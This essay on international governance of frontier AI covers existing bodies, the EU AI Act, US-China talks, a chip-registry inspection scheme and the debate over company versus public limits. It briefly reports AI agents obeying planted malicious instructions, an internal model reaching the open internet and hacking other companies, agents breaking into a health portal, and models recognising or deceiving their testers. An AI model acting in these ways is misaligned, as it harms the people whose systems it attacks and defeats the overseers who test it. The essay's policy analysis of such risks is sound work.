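American officials can supervise talks among American laboratories, but they cannot inspect a data centre in China or order a French company to stop training a model. Several public bodies already work on frontier AI across borders. The table sorts them by what they can make a developer or a state do.

| Body | What it can compel | From whom | Does it depend on access that companies grant? |
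|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, for anything unpublished |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, for anything unpublished |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, except for open weights |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, except for open weights |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Information, access for tests, safeguards, withdrawal of a model, fines | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | No |
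| Council of Europe convention on AI | Laws that protect rights, and reports on them | States that ratify it | That depends on each state's laws |
| UN Security Council | Almost any measure, including sanctions | All UN members, unless a permanent member vetoes it | No, it acts through states |

### The scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments nominate advisers, but independent experts write the text. It contains no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. The experts cannot require anyone to hand over documents, so when a laboratory keeps a test result secret, they can only point out that the evidence is missing.

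The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research each year without telling governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American vote did not stop the panel's work, but many of the companies with the most useful unpublished evidence are American and have little reason to share it with a panel their government opposed.

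Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. It argues that the UN's habit of seeking consensus pushes agreements towards the least that every member will accept. This criticism applies more to making rules than to assessing evidence, since a scientific panel can describe a danger before governments agree how to respond.

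Even counting accidents is difficult without a duty to report them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, which recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the rise may come from journalists paying more attention, and it misses accidents that companies keep quiet.

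### The government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, and does its own safety research. When the government announced the institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, a sum that Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. That was still enough to hire researchers who could find faults that companies had missed. But the institute has no legal right to see a model, and a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse it further access.

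Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the laboratories. IFP considers this a minimum and believes that managing a response to AI systems that do most AI research would take far more.

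Neither institute needs permission to test a model with open weights. In September 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. The finding may be sound, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept a competitor's government as a neutral examiner.

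An international network of ten such bodies has run joint tests since 2024. Its members include the European Commission's AI Office but no Chinese body. In December 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first exercise, testers in three countries examined the same open Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Finding such differences helps prepare for an international standard, because a limit based on test scores fails if two countries score the same model differently.

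The British institute also supplies a public good that companies use. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, and Anthropic's Petri runs on it. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the answers. The procedure can let the model write code or use other tools in an isolated environment. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run the same tasks on models from several companies, or change the scorer without rewriting the test.

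The institute's Alignment Project pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its first round gave £27 million to 60 projects. OpenAI's contribution equals about a fifth of that sum, and governments and charities also contributed. The Alignment Project would shrink if companies stopped contributing, but the institute could replace OpenAI's share with tax money more easily than it could replace access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

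### What can Europe order a laboratory to do?

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document each model, give technical information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that could cause "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

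On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, access to the model, including its source code, and it can appoint outside experts to examine it. It can then require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek. Unlike the British and American institutes, the Commission can fine a company for refusing access.

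Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Chatham House is doubtful. It describes a wider European retreat from safety towards competitiveness, and calls the Act's code of practice non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure. That description of the code is correct, but the duties behind it are law. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but Meta, which refused to sign, still has to obey the Act.

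The Act has two larger gaps. It exempts military and national-security uses, and it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The Act may therefore not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed, but signing does not bind a state. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect. It requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and allows each state to decide whether to apply the treaty directly to private companies or deal with them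 by other means. The parties report to one another, but the treaty gives nobody the power to inspect a laboratory and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He and President Trump agreed to begin a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House said the first talks would take place by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point statement that also covered tariffs (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The two governments did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ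 και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

A warning channel is easier to agree on than a limit, because both countries can gain from it without slowing down. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a similar case. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data.

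Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. The United States has not completed the first step. IFP points out that neither California's law nor a similar one in New York would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Without a federal reporting law, the president might learn of an accident from the news or from the Chinese government. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require a report within 72 hours, including for models in internal use.

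Before Trump's return visit in November, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described broader aims that included sharing good methods of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that he had also suggested the two sides could plan for agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

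The meeting in Shenzhen produced a narrower agreement. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

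An unwritten understanding can still have some value, since a general who wanted to automate a missile strike would now have to contradict his president. But Bessent's phrase covers only "major" operations and sets no standard for how much the person involved has to understand, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds might satisfy it.

The understanding also does not affect how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former American security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows (VOA). He argues that China is close enough to the United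 States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint unattractive.

### Who wants a new agency?

Other governments have asked for more. In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page paper suggesting a global system of supervision. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). More than 20 leaders then called for compulsory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

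The same week, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, after France had pressed it to take up the subject. The Council is the only international body that can bind every UN member without asking each to sign a treaty. It used this power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require all states to regulate frontier training, but the United States and China could each veto it.

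In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, who leaves office as UN secretary-general at the end of December, asked states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call, the voluntary declaration described earlier, before they can sell in a market. This would add a penalty to the declaration, which now has none. A group of countries could impose this condition without American or Chinese consent, as the EU already does with the AI Act, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that does not need customers in those countries.

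Governments could take up the proposals at two forums in 2027. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in June, continuing the series that began at Bletchley. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. He has also asked the AI Security Institute to work with companies on new international standards (Sada Elbalad's *كندا*). The United States and China both belong to the G20, though neither has signed the Paris call.

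The American position is the largest obstacle. During the Shenzhen trip, Trump repeated that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, but Chatham House judges that China could not accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' secret weights and training methods. An agency without such access would need another way to tell whether a Chinese laboratory had kept to a limit. Chatham House expects that serious international rules may come only after a crisis. The July attack prompted several discussions, but neither power has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors in.

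### How could an agency enforce a limit?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives the fullest plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He starts from the fact that a frontier model requires a very large number of special chips, which few companies can make and nobody can easily hide. His plan has four institutions:

- **National regulators** would license and watch the largest training runs in their own countries.
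- **An International AI Agency**, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write common standards and check that countries apply them.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would deny the best chips to countries that fail those checks, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports.
- **A joint project** of the United States, its allies and companies would eventually take over frontier training, at sites with heavy security.

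The first three would enforce a limit in six steps.

| Step | What would happen | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The rules apply to any training run above 10²⁶ calculations | The EU's line is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶ |
| Notice | The company tells its government before the run, and later has to argue that the run is safe or get permission | The EU requires notice but not permission |
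| Reporting | Data centres report how they use their chips, and chip makers report who buys them | No international system |
| Inspection | Auditors visit the largest data centres and compare what they find with the reports | No international system |
| Release | A regulator decides, after outside tests, whether the company may release the model | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Breach | The regulator halts the run and punishes the company; other countries can stop selling it chips | The United States restricts chip sales to China, but not as a penalty for unsafe training |

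Inspectors might need to cover only a few sites, as a rough calculation shows. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. To reach 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days, a company needs about 29,000 of them running continuously. They would fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town. Belfield cites an estimate that such advanced chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agency could ignore nearly all the world's computers.

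The companies that make and buy most of these chips could start a registry without waiting for a treaty. Belfield names six whose reports would be enough: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique number, and if a chip went missing, its last holder would have to explain why.

Auditors could then check chips remotely, for example by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is calculating. A similar test can show where a chip is, because signals take time to travel and a prompt answer cannot have come from far away. Inspectors would visit mainly to confirm that nobody had tampered with these features.

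If they find an undeclared run, the national regulator orders the company to stop and can penalise both the laboratory and the data centre's owner. If the government refuses to act, the agency reports the country for not complying, and members of the chips agreement stop selling it chips until it does. Belfield thinks this threat would be strong, because chips go out of date within months or a few years and a country cannot stay at the frontier with old stock.

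The weakness of cutting off future chip supplies is that it does not stop a training run already under way. A company that breaks the limit could finish its model in 100 days and copy the weights to another country before any shortage hurt it. Belfield considers a faster remedy, in which each chip needs a regularly renewed electronic permit and slows down or stops without one. Governments that bought such chips would have to trust the issuer not to shut down their hospitals' computers during a trade dispute.

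Nuclear inspection shows that an international agency can detect violations without the power to punish them. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, but North Korea refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments 14 years' warning, but those governments could not agree on a response that worked, and with AI they might have only a few weeks' warning.

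Belfield's plan would also be much easier to enforce against some countries than others. The active members of the chips agreement would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control most of the supply chain. They could cut off a Gulf state that ignored the rules. But cutting off the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips and most frontier laboratories train their models, would require four of its allies to act against it. An American president could therefore break the limit with much less risk than any other leader.

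Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, but argues that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. Chinese institutions see export controls differently. In a report from a Chinese-led internet body with contributors from several countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say treating AI as a zero-sum contest leaves less room to cooperate. The threat of losing access to chips makes the limit enforceable, but it also gives China a reason to build its own, and the threat no longer works once China can do that.

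### What can inspectors not yet check?

National rules need little new technology, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. An agreement between rivals is harder, since neither would trust the other's courts. IFP describes four tools that might let one country check another's data centres without learning its secrets:

- Meters outside the servers record power use and other signals, from which an analyst infers what kind of work the chips are doing.
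- Secure parts inside the chips certify facts about how a company uses them.
- An automatic system repeats a small sample of the calculations and confirms that they match what the company declared.
- An AI system that both sides trust reads the confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then erases its memory.

None of these tools is ready. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology, and most of the tools have never reached a working prototype. The last tool, an AI inspector, is harder still because the two countries would have to agree on one while their own laboratories struggle to keep models from deceiving their testers.

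Whether China keeps objecting to inspection could depend on these tools. A power meter reveals much less than an inspector who can read a model's weights, so a government that refuses the inspector might accept the meter. The tools also affect which limits countries can agree on. A satellite can show whether a data centre is running, but it can't tell a forbidden training run from a million people using a chatbot. With only crude tools, rivals could verify only a promise to turn the machines off. IFP warns that slowing AI development could then become "a euphemism for pausing it".

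Fear of losing trade secrets has blocked inspections before. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He suggests that inspectors only check a random selection of chips for tampering. This would protect a laboratory's methods, but it relies entirely on the remote monitoring being sound.

IFP proposes competitions to test whether cheating on agreements about chip use can be detected. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. The equipment might cost tens of millions of dollars, much less than training one leading model. IFP also wants companies and the government to build a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify, because parts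 that work separately may fail when combined.

Even perfect monitoring works only in data centres that inspectors know about. A country could declare ten sites and train its best model at an eleventh. Other governments would have to rely on satellite images, records of chip sales, and spies to find it. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies start preparing to search for such sites now, because governments may want a deal before less intrusive tools exist. An international agency would then depend on evidence from a few powerful members' intelligence agencies, which the accused country would dispute.

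### What happens when training gets cheaper?

Regulators use compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger because they can measure compute before training starts, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. The link between compute and ability changes as researchers find better methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

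At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁵ in 27 months. A company could then train an equally capable model without having to notify anyone under the 10²⁶ rule. Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the same change could take less than a year and a half or nearly four years.

Cheating also becomes easier to hide as training a given model takes fewer chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and a company secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If auditors check 100 chips at random, and every check is accurate, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used in the run. Once the same model needs only 2,900 chips, the chance falls to 25%. The auditors would have to check about ten times as many chips to bring it back to 95%.

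Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only the few largest training runs. This suits an agency concerned mainly with new and unknown abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. But if the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a virus, the threshold would have to fall as training became cheaper. Within a few years it might cover hundreds of companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and the agency would lose the advantage of having few places to watch.

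Measuring training compute also misses some ways of improving a model. A developer can let a finished model spend longer on each answer, or train a small model on a larger one's output. Some of this work can happen after the main training run, and rules might differ in how they count it. Belfield acknowledges that major gains in efficiency, or methods of training across many scattered sites, would make his proposals much less attractive.

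The EU's approach partly deals with this, since the Commission can apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities justify them. An international agency could likewise use compute to decide which models to examine first, and base the limit itself on tests. It would then depend on those tests, though models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. It would also learn of the danger from smaller models only after they had been trained.

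Better methods also spread to other developers. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. If that gap held, a rule that stopped only the largest training runs would delay a dangerous ability at the leading laboratories, but the developers behind them would keep approaching it with runs too small for the rule to cover. The delay could still allow time to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but the agency would need to know how quickly the other developers were catching up, and nobody has to report the smaller runs.

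## Should companies or public bodies set the limits?

Even an agency that could monitor every chip would need someone to decide which models are too dangerous to train or release. Laboratories now mostly make this decision, although the European Commission can overrule them in the EU market. Most people in the debate don't want to leave the decision with companies permanently, but they disagree about how much to rely on companies until there are laws, how much power officials should then have, and who should keep the officials in check.

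### Do companies know best?

If a laboratory's new model does well in a test of practical virus research, somebody has to judge whether it could help a novice make a weapon or has only memorised textbooks. The laboratory's staff know how they trained the model and can run another test the same afternoon, while an official may have only a written report.

Dario Amodei made a general version of this argument in the essay that accompanied Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026. He cited the idea, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

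Setting good limits requires detailed knowledge of the models. The argument for letting companies set them also assumes that only companies can have this knowledge, which is only partly true. Outsiders know less mainly because companies keep their methods and test results secret. METR's staff could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research once the company let them read its private report. A regulator that had similar access and paid well could also learn a great deal.

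Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, and he does not conclude that companies should have the final say. An aircraft maker's engineers know more about a new wing than the agency does, but the company still needs a certificate. Lawfare recommends that policymakers treat Amodei's views with some scepticism because he has a large financial stake in the outcome. Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them before writing a rule, but it does not entitle them to judge their own compliance.

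Companies can also misjudge which precautions matter. Amodei writes that when Anthropic sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the unimportant ones can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from it. He uses this experience to argue against legislating too early, since a company's own policy is easier to correct than a law. But it also shows that the people closest to the models could not predict which rules would be useful.

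Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that approving models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). This is a strong objection to trusting a good test result, but a weaker one to blocking a model that has done badly, because a test can reveal a danger even if it can't prove that there are no others.

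### Who can act in time?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary action. Amodei wrote in September that passing laws takes time while AI advances quickly, so companies should agree on standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic acted on this in November. Without needing a vote in Congress, it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

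But a government that already has a legal power can use it quickly. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Because legislatures are slow to create such powers, the need for speed is also a reason to pass a law before the next emergency. In the meantime, a company can tighten or loosen its safeguards within days.

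A law passed early may address the wrong danger. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology's effects are hard to predict until the technology has become hard to control. He says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill. A treaty can be even harder to correct than a law, because changing it may require dozens of governments to agree.

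Legislators and diplomats can reduce this problem by fixing the goals and leaving the details to a body that can revise them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would have officials review at least once a year which companies and models the rules cover, and would over time replace compute thresholds with tests of ability. Treaties can also allow for revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority of member countries can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds all members without new ratification. Adding a chemical to the list takes longer. An AI treaty could likewise have a quick procedure for updating tests and a slower one for covering a new kind of risk.

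### Can governments be trusted with the power to stop a model?

The easier it is for officials to change the rules, the more chances they have to misuse them. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). That is unfair to Amodei's earlier work. In June he proposed limiting the government's power to four named risks and protecting against political favouritism, and wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

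The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the forced suspension of its models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The ban followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company's limits can therefore protect people from their own government, which is perhaps the strongest reason not to give a state complete control.

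The same events show that weak AI law does not stop governments from intervening. The US government had no general law on frontier AI, but it could still cancel contracts and restrict exports. A statute that named the grounds for stopping a model and let the company appeal to a judge might give better protection than the current mix of powers written for other purposes. Fear of political abuse is a reason to limit officials' powers and have courts review their use, but it doesn't justify making a chief executive's decision final, since chief executives can abuse power too.

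Rivalry between states is a separate problem. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither reaction suggests that the two governments will soon sign a treaty to slow AI development in both countries.

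Competition between states weakens the case for voluntary restraint by companies as much as the case for public limits, although people sometimes treat it as a reason to rely on companies. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first, and a company that believes this has the same reason as its government to continue development. A government that wants to win the race can also pressure a cautious laboratory or give its contracts to another one.

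Companies can also add to the rivalry. Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, which The Decoder calls Cold War logic. Scholars of international relations call it a "security dilemma" when one country's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. Better chip controls may keep China behind for a while, but they also make it harder for Beijing to trust an offer of joint restraint.

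Rivalry between countries is less of an obstacle to precautions that also help a country compete. Protecting model weights from foreign spies makes the public safer and helps a country keep its lead, so a government could require it even if other countries don't. A limit on capability is much harder to impose, because a country that adopts one alone may fall behind.

### Karpf's case against letting the industry pace itself

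*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after Amodei's September essay, argues that the AI industry should not police itself. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In Karpf's view, each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way.

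Karpf objects most to the plan for embedded evaluators. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whom banks admit only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills who was paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. If evaluators instead earned similar salaries from people who had invested in Anthropic, they would hardly be independent. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts the firm approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

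Karpf overstates one point when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself effectively. In the September essay, Amodei also called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. In November he went further, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf's criticism applies better to the arrangements companies have made for the period before there is a law.

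The Enron comparison also shows that legally requiring an audit is not enough. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid its auditor, and bought lucrative consulting from the same firm. A law that only required laboratories to hire an evaluator could repeat that mistake. The main federal supervisor of national banks is also funded by the industry, but it collects fees from all the banks and chooses which examiners to send to each one. Even so, bank examiners can leave for better-paid jobs at banks, so a public AI inspectorate would need competitive salaries or a waiting period before its staff could join a laboratory.

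Anthropic's November announcement supports Karpf's point about revision. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described his company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them is a 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier can work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because a company that waited three months alone would lose ground to its rivals. If so, competition has set the length of the precaution, which is what Karpf objects to.

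### Whom does a decision bind, and who gets a say?

A company's policy has one advantage over a national law, which is that it can apply more easily across borders. If Anthropic decides that Claude should not explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the rule can apply in Nairobi and New York on the same day. Congress cannot give orders to a French laboratory that has no business in the United States.

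In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a good company can also influence its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone turns down another laboratory to join Anthropic because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the other laboratory why. He says that after a few such messages, the other laboratory almost always becomes more interested in the practice.

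This is a plausible way for research norms to spread, although the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that to lead by example, Anthropic has to build ever more powerful models, which encourages others to build them too. Recruitment gives a laboratory little reason to accept a limit that would cost it billions, especially if its staff don't mind the danger. Google kept launching new models while Anthropic was delaying its next one. Freedom Bunker counted four Google launches between mid-October and 18 November.

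Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of leading by example, accepts that influence has limits. He argues that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine (Diario TI). On this point he agrees with those who want public authority.

National laws leave gaps as well. Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A newcomer that spent $900 million and had no customers yet could train a very capable model and remain exempt. An open-weight developer abroad could release a model that Americans could download. Governments can narrow these gaps by basing the rules on a model's abilities and by working together, but a company has no comparable power over careless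 competitors.

The last argument for public authority is that people should have some say in decisions that could seriously affect their lives. This premise underlies OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which says that decisions about the most powerful systems need strong public oversight and that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI operates. People who might catch an engineered disease cannot avoid that risk by refusing to buy a company's product, and only the company's directors and shareholders can vote on its decisions.

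One reply is that governments do not represent everyone either. A Kenyan has no more influence over the US Commerce Department than over OpenAI's board. International bodies usually represent states, some with unelected governments, and in the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports national law mainly for a country's own citizens. For dangers that would cross borders, it supports giving other countries a say, even an imperfect one. States could agree on which risks are unacceptable and let technical staff judge whether a particular model poses them, without holding an international vote on every model.

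### Would the rules favour the companies that helped write them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. Le Pogam similarly fears that laboratories with large legal teams will write the rules and then keep everyone else out.

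Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, but a company that grows past them is still at a disadvantage to larger ones. Suppose that testing, audits and security cost $50 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for an established company that earns $50 billion. The established company also has years of practice with the tests, which it may have helped to design. Lawmakers could phase in the duties as a company grows or have the regulator pay for some of the testing.

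Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so it might fail a safety review that a closed model with the same abilities would pass. The difference may be justified, but it would also remove a free competitor to closed models, which is a good reason not to let the companies that sell them write the test.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Westover and Sheffield fear that under Amodei's plan, companies could continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval". Such rules could mislead the public and make it harder to pass a stricter law, even though they would keep nobody out of the market.

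Neither kind of capture is a good reason to let companies set their own limits. A company that writes its own policy already has all the influence critics fear it might gain over a regulator. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by publishing drafts early and hearing from smaller developers, academics and consumer groups as well as the largest laboratories.

### What are OpenAI and Anthropic asking for?

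The two companies' proposals differ most on whether officials could stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a dangerous model | What would happen to US state laws on the same risks | International role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | An international authority | Not discussed | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Nobody named | A comprehensive federal law would replace them | Bodies to help coordinate, as an idea for policymakers to start considering |
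| Anthropic, June 2026 | The federal government | Only a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework could replace them | Cooperation in a coalition led by democracies |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The bill would override some of them | None reported |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Regulators, who could also block training and internal use | States could go further in most areas | Coordination with China alongside chip controls |

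In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The week before, Altman had asked Congress for a new agency to license large models, Quartz reported. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what the international agency might require, and that individual countries could then make it compulsory. It wanted models below a high threshold of ability, which at the time included its own, to be exempt from licences and audits.

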